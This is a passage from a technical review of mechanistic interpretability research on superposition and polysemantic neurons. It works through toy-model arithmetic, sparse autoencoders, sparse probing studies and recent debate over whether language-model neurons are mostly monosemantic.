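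Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron when there is no superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Its input always has exactly one of four equally likely features, A to D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This is not superposition, because nothing in the network distinguishes A from B. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and those neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

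### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues made up data in which the features are known. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$, and tries to reconstruct it:

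$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$, and the product $W_j \cdot W_i$ is the amount by which an active feature $i$ leaks into the reconstruction of feature $j$. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. It stands in for how much a real feature would help a model's predictions.

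Without the ReLU, the network represents the $m$ most important features at right angles and doesn't represent the others, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does this only on dense data. Elhage and colleagues trained it with five features of differing importance and two dimensions. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

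### Five features in two dimensions

The directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If they have length 1, each feature's product with its two neighbours is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and its product with the other two is $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the reconstruction before the bias and the ReLU is

$$W^{T}Wx = (1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

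The ReLU removes the two negative leaks. A bias of −0.31 on every feature also removes the two positive ones, leaving (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The active feature is now too small, but longer directions can correct this. Gurnee and colleagues give the exact solution for $n$ features spaced evenly around a circle, when exactly one of them is on:

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{n}$$

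where $\alpha$ is the length of each direction. For the pentagon, $\alpha$ is 1.20 and $b$ is −0.45, and the reconstruction is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

To see why the ReLU matters so much, take five equally important features and add up the squared errors over five inputs, each with one feature at 1 and the rest at 0. With no bias and directions of length 1, the totals are:

| Arrangement | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
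|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three left out | 3 | 3 |
| Four features in two opposite pairs, one left out | 5 | 1 |
| All five in a pentagon | 7.5 | 0.95 |

Without the ReLU, every leak counts as an error, and leaving some features out is better than packing them all in. With the ReLU, negative leaks do no harm when only one feature is active. The bias and the longer directions then reduce the pentagon's error to zero.

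The trick distorts features that vary in strength. With the values of $\alpha$ and $b$ above, a feature at 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and any feature below 0.31 comes back as 0.

It also fails when certain features are active at the same time. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their sum points exactly towards feature 2, which lies between them. The reconstruction is then 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3.

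### Why sparsity makes this pay

Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. Representing a feature helps only when it is active, so the benefit is proportional to $p$. The probability that two independent features are active together is $p^2$, which shrinks much faster as $p$ falls. With five equally important features, Elhage and colleagues found a regular pentagon at $p = 0.05$, where only 2% of inputs have two or more active features, compared with 81% at $p = 0.5$.

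For any one feature there are three possible outcomes: the network ignores it, gives it a dimension of its own, or makes it share. The transitions between them are sharp. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that a feature gets as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has $D_i = 1$, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5.

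Which features share a dimension also depends on how often they occur together. Features that tend to be active together mostly ended up at right angles, while features that are never active together ended up in opposite directions. A polysemantic neuron may therefore combine unrelated things because they rarely appear in the same text.

The compressed vector $h$ has no privileged basis, so this network cannot show what happens to individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network, with a ReLU on its hidden layer, to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Every neuron served one feature when the data was dense, and every neuron was highly polysemantic when it was very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, the layer contained both types of neuron, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons.

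Many of those neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its main feature, so someone who looked only at those activations would think the neuron was monosemantic.

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, at least on data designed to be sparse. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

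### How many directions fit?

Only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A standard argument makes this concrete. The chance that two random directions have a cosine above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, so it is possible to choose about

$$N \approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

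directions with every overlap smaller than $\varepsilon$. For the 768 dimensions of BERT-base's residual stream, this guarantees about 2,200 directions if the overlaps may reach 0.2, and about 32 million if they may reach 0.3. At 0.1, it guarantees only seven, far fewer than the 768 that are available at exact right angles. Exponential growth therefore helps a network of this size only if it can tolerate moderate overlaps.

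Even when there is room for the directions, the leaks from all active features add up. If $k$ features are active in random directions, the total leak onto an inactive one is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 30 active features and 768 dimensions, that is about 0.2.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) derives how many features can be active before the toy model's readout fails. The readout succeeds when $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$ is nonzero for exactly the active features. If the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, it succeeds for every combination of up to roughly $\sqrt{d}$ active features. If a small chance of failure is acceptable, the limit rises to roughly $d/\log n$ features active on average. For $d = 768$, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 28, though both limits hold only up to constant factors.

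The number of features a network can use may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of directions. If each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features also raises the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the usable number then grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, by a factor that is larger for sparser features.

### Composition is another way to use several neurons

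If a property takes many neurons, superposition is only one possible reason. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates it from composition, where an object's description consists of several independent features. His examples are codes for coloured shapes, which he takes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. With four colours and four shapes there are 16 objects, and neurons that are either on or off could represent them in these ways:

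| Code | Neurons needed | How it represents a red triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron responds only to red triangles |
| Composition | 8 | The neuron for "red" and the neuron for "triangle" are both on |
| Superposition | 4 | A pattern such as 0110, with no neuron for either property |

Under composition, the representation of a red triangle is distributed over two neurons, but each neuron has a clear meaning. Under superposition, each neuron responds to half of all the objects, and most colours and shapes can't be read out with a linear probe. The code also can't represent two objects at once. If the objects coded 0110 and 0011 are both present, the active neurons form 0111, which already stands for something else.

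Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 patterns. If they represent four features that combine freely, all 16 are in use, but if most combinations never occur, the unused patterns can represent other features. Real features probably fall between these two cases, so a network could mix the strategies, for example by superposing colours in one group of neurons and shapes in another.

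These codes are hard to tell apart with probes. A linear probe could predict "red" perfectly from the local code by adding up the four neurons for red objects, even though that code has no feature for "red". Similarly, a probe for plural proper nouns might need several neurons because it combines "plural" with "proper noun" or because it has to separate overlapping features, and the number of neurons would be the same in either case.

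### How sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition

If a layer's activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, it should be possible to find those directions and list which ones are active. Sparse autoencoders attempt this. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector $x$ of an MLP layer as

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\bigr)_i$$

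Each $d_i$ is a direction in the learned dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is. The matrix $W_e$ and the biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ are also learned. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the $f_i$, so most entries are zero on any given token. For the pentagon, an autoencoder with five entries should ideally recover five numbers from the two in $h$, with only one of the five active most of the time.

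The encoder is a matrix, a bias and a ReLU, much like an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues chose this simple method partly because a more powerful one might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied dictionary learning to a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons, using activations from 8 billion tokens. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the analysis mostly used one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons.

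One entry responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The entry's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The toy model suggests that languages would share neurons, because they rarely occur together.

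A similar entry appeared for a second transformer trained from a different random start, and the two entries' activations had a correlation of 0.91. The feature is therefore less likely to be an accident of one training run.

The size of the dictionary is weaker evidence, because the researcher chooses it. An autoencoder with 4,096 entries will describe 512 neurons in 4,096 pieces whether or not the network has that many features. Good scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

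Dictionaries may also be far too small to cover all of a model's features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes one with 13 million features for a version of Claude, a much larger model. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. The note suggests that Claude could have at least a hundred times as many features, most of them too rare for the method to find.

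### Testing superposition with sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in ordinary language models with linear probes, which earlier researchers had used on BERT. They trained each probe on the MLP neurons of a single layer and let it use at most $k$ of them. With $k = 1$, the probe finds the best single neuron for a feature. If accuracy rises steeply as $k$ grows, the layer probably spreads the feature over several neurons.

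They used seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons and the largest 524,288. The probes covered more than 100 yes-or-no features in ten groups, including:

- part of speech, grammatical relations and properties such as tense
- the language of a text, the programming language of a file and the source of a document
- compound words such as "social security"
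- facts about people, such as their occupation or sex
- capital letters, digits and the parts of a mathematical formula.

The method for choosing neurons made little difference. A simple ranking much like Probeless worked almost as well as a computationally intensive search for the optimal set. The probes were scored with F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every positive example and flags no negative ones. In the best layer for each feature, probes on the top neuron averaged 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the averages were 0.89 for the top neurons and 0.76 for random ones.

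Early layers gave the clearest signs of superposition. A model reads "social security" as two tokens, and there are far more such phrases than neurons. For 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to separate the full phrase from phrases that contain only one of its words. Many single neurons separated them almost perfectly. But across a broader range of text, the same neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

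The model can still identify a phrase by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security", and every other phrase activates at most one of them. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other token combinations they observed. This method suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so two never activate the neurons at once.

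Features could also look spread out because they are rotated relative to the neurons' axes, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on random combinations of neurons in the early layers of Pythia 1B. Individual neurons predicted the compound words better than the random combinations did, so the neurons' own axes matter, and rotation alone is unlikely to explain why the features look spread out.

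Gurnee and colleagues also found long input weight vectors and strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This fits the circle construction, where increasing the number of features from five to ten changes the bias from −0.45 to −4.2 and the length of each direction from 1.2 to 2.3. But the construction describes how a network stores features, not how MLP neurons compute them. Gurnee and colleagues also accept that something else could cause the same pattern in the weights.

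The evidence also doesn't show that there are more features than neurons, which is the standard Gurnee and colleagues set for showing superposition conclusively. They tested only 21 compound words. They argue for the larger number of features on grounds of plausibility, for instance that GPT-3 probably encodes information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million).

Some neurons in the middle layers each seemed to represent only one feature, usually a property of the whole text. There were neurons for French, for code in the language Go and for US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss on French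 text by only 0.2%.

Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons "seemingly" monosemantic, because nobody can check every rare phrase that might activate them. One neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from random text with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the random examples to lower the score.

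Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated with size, but those for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple features, such as capital letters, may even spread across more neurons, because a large model can have separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

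A few features never became concentrated in a small number of neurons. A probe for false statements needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it detected surprising text rather than falsehood. A neuron that predicted a feature well also did not always matter on its own. Zeroing individual neurons that predicted a person's sex or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either an earlier layer had already computed the fact or other neurons also encoded it. They support the second explanation by citing the redundancy that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT.

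## Do single neurons really mix unrelated concepts?

By 2023, many researchers had concluded that most neurons in language models have no single meaning. They based this on examples like the Pythia neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and on attempts to describe thousands of neurons. Several studies from late 2026 come close to the opposite conclusion.

The two sides disagree partly about the facts, but they also measure different things. Some studies examine what makes a neuron fire, others what it adds to the residual stream when it fires, and others how many neurons a model uses for one fact. A neuron could fire on unrelated texts and still add the same thing each time. A model could also spread each fact over hundreds of neurons that are each easy to understand.

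### Early attempts to describe neurons

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts on which it is most active and look for something they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with several collections of sentences. They found that a neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another. Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons researchers moved away from studying neurons.

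Suppose a neuron is equally active on chemical formulas and lines of verse. In a collection where formulas outnumber verse by a thousand to one, there is a 99% chance that the ten strongest activations will all be on formulas. In a collection of poetry, they will all be on verse. In both cases, a researcher who looks only at those ten activations will describe the neuron as responding to one concept and miss the other.

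Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT's output dimensions, which there is less reason to treat as natural units than MLP neurons. They also found the same effect for linear combinations of dimensions, so their result is mainly a warning about judging any unit from one kind of text.

In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, a single MLP neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons and SAE features without knowing which was which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. But this model has only 512 MLP neurons to represent everything in its training text, so it may be a poor guide to larger models.

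*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) covered far more neurons than the other study, applying an automated method to all 307,200 MLP neurons of the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read texts that activate a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The score measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

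The method explained about 1.7% of the neurons well by the most generous measure, which required a score above 0.7 on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. At a score of 0.7, an explanation accounts for about half the variance ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). Only about 0.2% of the neurons passed on random texts alone. A neuron can fail because it mixes concepts, but also because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation or made poor predictions from a good one. The 1.7% is therefore closer to a lower limit on the share of neurons with a simple meaning than to an estimate of it.

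### The cat-and-car neuron, reinterpreted

The most famous mixed neuron, in the 2014 image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped make the case for superposition in this network, now argues that he and others misinterpreted the neuron.

According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone's account of Nick Cammarata's essay, the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. "V shapes" explains the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it covers images that neither word would predict.

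The earlier error came partly from the method. Researchers had synthesised an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible to see what the neuron responds to. The network's training images include many animals, so the synthesis tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to a shape. The new method keeps the activations produced by the synthesised image closer to those produced by real photographs.

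A second classic example involved several neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 connects to a set of apparent dog neurons in a later layer. They inferred that the network was storing "car" in a combination of these neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs.

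Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 after shrinking one of its layers from 480 neurons to 10. Leiphone reports that these 10 neurons became broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected a curve at a different angle. If networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons when they run out of neurons, these 10 should have been thoroughly mixed.

This experiment is less decisive than it seems because the toy model of Elhage and colleagues predicts superposition only when features are sparse. Curves are not sparse, since they appear in almost every photograph. A stronger test would squeeze a layer that represents many rare and unrelated things, such as compound words in a language model.

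Cammarata also studied the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but not the model's size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This suggests that a training problem, and not only a shortage of neurons, can cause mixed neurons. It's less clear whether anything similar happened in the language models of 2023.

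### Two poles for each neuron

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages are a rough indication, not a precise measurement.

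A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The MLP neurons in most recent models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, because each one multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the vector that the MLP receives, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two sets of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. It is large when $g \cdot x$ is positive and close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is very negative, so the neuron is strongly active mainly when the gate is open. The second factor then decides the sign:

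| $g\cdot x$ | $u\cdot x$ | SiLU of $g\cdot x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.3 |

Counting poles separately makes neurons look less polysemantic. A neuron that is positive on text about the *Titanic* and negative on legal contracts would count as two poles with one job each, but a rater who saw both poles together might call the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

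Positive and negative activations are worth separating, however, because a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds and so affects the rest of the model differently. The neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied used a ReLU, so their activations could not be negative.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, which gives about 3.3 million poles. If 2–4% of them remain unexplained, that still leaves 66,000 to 131,000.

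The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, count different units and use different definitions of success, so the rise from one to the other does not measure how much language models have changed. Auditing GPT-2 XL with 2026 methods would show how much of the difference comes from better tools, which Cammarata believes explain a large part of it.

### Weak activations can change the answer

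A neuron's strongest activations are usually the easiest to interpret. In Cammarata's audit, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to people connected with him. Whether these neurons encode a single concept depends partly on how many of their weaker activations one counts.

Over a million tokens of text, a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens about the *Titanic*, 4 on 1,000 tokens about tax law, and close to zero on the rest.

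| Tokens to examine | How many | *Titanic* | Tax law | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above half the maximum activation | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Above a third of the maximum | 1,100 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| The top 1% of tokens | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 89% |

The neuron appears to encode one concept under the first rule, two unrelated concepts under the second, and no clear concept under the third. The first rule also leaves out most of what the neuron does. Its activations sum to 1,000 for the *Titanic* and 4,000 for tax law, so if its effect is proportional to its activation, tax law accounts for 80% of the effect.

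Cammarata argues that weak activations mostly add related concepts, and that many apparently unrelated activations are errors of the tools. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, often fires because the word "boat" comes next, which a tool that uses only the preceding text will miss. When he considers only strong activations in the small samples he has examined most closely, about 97% of the mixtures or single functions are non-arbitrary.

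His claim about relatedness is harder to test. He proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", in which the new things a neuron detects branch off from earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone gives another example, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to detect other yellow objects, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli.

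A long enough chain of steps can connect almost any two things, so an explanation built after seeing the activations is fairly weak evidence. Cammarata's report that he has watched neurons grow this way during training is better evidence, and predicting a neuron's next offshoot before it appears would be more convincing still. Even if the history is right, anyone interpreting the finished neuron has to account for both rapeseed and broccoli.

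### Grouping activations by circuit

Tigges and colleagues avoid some of these judgements by grouping a neuron's activations by the circuits they take part in. Each time the neuron fires strongly, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then cluster similar cases into what they call modes. Two texts on seemingly unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in processing both.

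In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode have only a few. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This method measures something somewhat different from what the 2023 raters judged. A neuron with one mode has one role in the network, which is arguably what matters for understanding the computation, but the neuron need not correspond to one human concept. If the neurons that drive it respond to several unrelated things themselves, unrelated texts could activate the same circuit and fall in the same mode.

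### How good are the new descriptions?

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In the first test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. The description "responds to computer code" would distinguish passages that activate Gurnee and colleagues' Go neuron from most random passages, but it omits what is specific about the neuron. Harder tests would include near misses, such as "return" in Python.

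The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how reliable a description is for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a judge using the description misses 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and wrongly selects 5% of the others. If the neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, the judge finds 95 of them and wrongly selects 4,995, so only about 2% of its selections are correct.

The second test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron from the model, which increases the loss, and then put back activations that a judge model had predicted token by token from the description. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored:

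$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}} \approx 0.73$$

where $L$ is the loss and $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the lowest loss that such a repair could reach. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be restored, the description would recover about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

This is stronger evidence than detection because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. By contrast, the score Bills and colleagues used rewarded correct predictions whether or not the model depended on them. The activations the model depends on most are also the easiest to describe, so Tigges and colleagues' descriptions may capture most of what matters while leaving many weak activations unexplained.

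They also used the descriptions to write texts that activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible must have identified something that activates the neuron. It could still be incomplete, because someone writing from a description has no reason to include triggers that it omits.

The problem Bolukbasi and colleagues identified therefore remains. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what text the study used and suggests several kinds that might give different results: patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely. The post contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions fail on such text. But if interpretability is meant to anticipate unexpected behaviour,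 as testingthewaters argues, descriptions that work only on ordinary text are not enough.

### Does the router do the sorting?

Another objection applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each neuron in these models receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so a neuron could look selective because the router has already filtered its input. For example, if an expert receives only computer code, a neuron that would respond to any opening bracket, in code or in prose, will look like a code neuron.

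inneratom-ai tested this in two such models. The measure of selectivity was whether a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. Neurons looked unusually selective when measured on the tokens that the router had sent them. But when the study grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in these models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

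This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it. inneratom-ai has not yet run the test on that model. Routing also can't explain the result for Qwen3-32B, because it is a dense model. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar.

It is also debatable whether selectivity that comes from the router should count against a neuron. In normal operation, the neuron never receives the tokens the router sends elsewhere, so "responds to brackets in code" accurately describes its behaviour in that model. The router's role matters more for claims about neurons in general. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

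### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap instead studied the meaning of each neuron's output vector, the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream.

Researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate a vector into words that the model is representing. A Jacobian records how much a slight change to each number in an earlier vector changes each number in a later one. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, and uses this map for the translation.

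One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an existing automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Some consistency is inevitable because each neuron's vector is fixed, so apart from reversing its sign, a neuron cannot add "John" on one text and something entirely different on another. The result is informative because it shows that the vector itself rarely combines unrelated concepts.

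That is evidence against superposition in these neurons. If a neuron served several unrelated features, its vector would have to include a component for each, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted components. The J-lens should then often show a mixture.

The result depends on the lens, however. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens, and presented an improved version that mostly discards them. The lens also translates vectors into words, so it could miss a concept that has no obvious word, or a small second component that still affects later layers. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it cannot be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%.

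Other researchers at Anthropic still start from the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) described neurons as polysemantic because each activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. This could be true even of a neuron whose vector has one readable meaning. Adding "John" might help one circuit to name a tool and another to recognise a biblical subject, which counts as one contribution if we look at the vector but two if we look at what later layers do with it.

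In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. On this view, an MLP neuron can have a clear meaning even though the vector it adds to the residual stream overlaps with many others there.

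### One fact in many neurons

An interpretable neuron rarely encodes a whole fact, but Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. For a fact about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, one might expect some neurons for passwords, some for hacking tools and some for the name "John".

This would be closer to composition, in Olah's sense, than to superposition, but counting neurons cannot distinguish the two explanations. The evidence again depends on a judgement about what is "related", though that judgement is easier here because the fact is known in advance.

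Shone and Dunlap's second article gives some idea of how useful readable neurons are in practice. They selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, without training anything on labelled examples. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers, possibly because no small set of neurons covers everything that counts as harmful. The neurons' vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

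Much of the criticism of Cammarata's essay concerns this gap between neurons and whole models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes several researchers. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

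Turner and colleagues describe one reason why combinations of neurons could remain hard to interpret even if each neuron represented only one concept. Researchers can calculate the strength of the connection between two neurons in different layers from their weights. But because all these connections pass through the narrower residual stream, some of them are interference, which is useless or even harmful to the model. Two neurons that are never active together can still have a strong connection, so someone reading the weights may see a circuit where the model has none.

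## Does superposition account for the redundancy and the spread?

Superposition can explain why a probe works without most of BERT's neurons even if the network has no spare capacity. But most BERT-era results would look much the same if the network had fewer features than dimensions and spread each feature over many neurons. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing many properties at once, and the probing studies examined one task at a time.

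### Spare for one task, but not for all of them

Suppose a probe has to tell singular nouns from plural ones, and both are equally common. Each of BERT's 9,984 output dimensions is on average 0.2 standard deviations higher for one of the two, with independent noise. The probe flips signs where necessary and adds up $m$ neurons. The sums for the two classes then differ by $0.2m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$, so the best cut-off is right with probability

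$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2\,m}{2\sqrt{m}}\right) = \Phi(0.1\sqrt{m})$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. One neuron gives 54% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. A random 77 neurons, a tenth of one layer, give about 81%, while 300 give 96% and 1,000 give 99.9%.

About 354 neurons come within 3% of the full set's accuracy, the tolerance Dalvi and colleagues allowed. By their measure, 96% of the neurons would be redundant for this task. Yet no neuron duplicates another, since the correlation between any two is only about 0.01. Dalvi and colleagues' clustering would not merge them even at a threshold of 0.9. The singular–plural difference also accounts for only about 1% of each neuron's variance, so the same neurons could encode a lot of other information.

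Whether the network has spare capacity depends on what else its neurons encode. If the rest of each neuron's activity comes from 99 other yes-or-no properties, each with its own random pattern of positive and negative shifts across the neurons, then every neuron responds to 100 properties and is polysemantic. But any 100 neurons give 100 equations in 100 unknowns, so a probe could almost always recover every property exactly from those 100. The other 9,884 neurons are spare, and the network has no superposition.

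If a layer represents 50,000 properties, of which only a few are active on any given word, removing any neuron adds a little interference to all of them. With 30 active properties in random directions, cutting the layer from 768 dimensions to 384 raises the typical interference with an inactive property from about 0.20 to 0.28. A probe for one common property might still need only a few hundred neurons.

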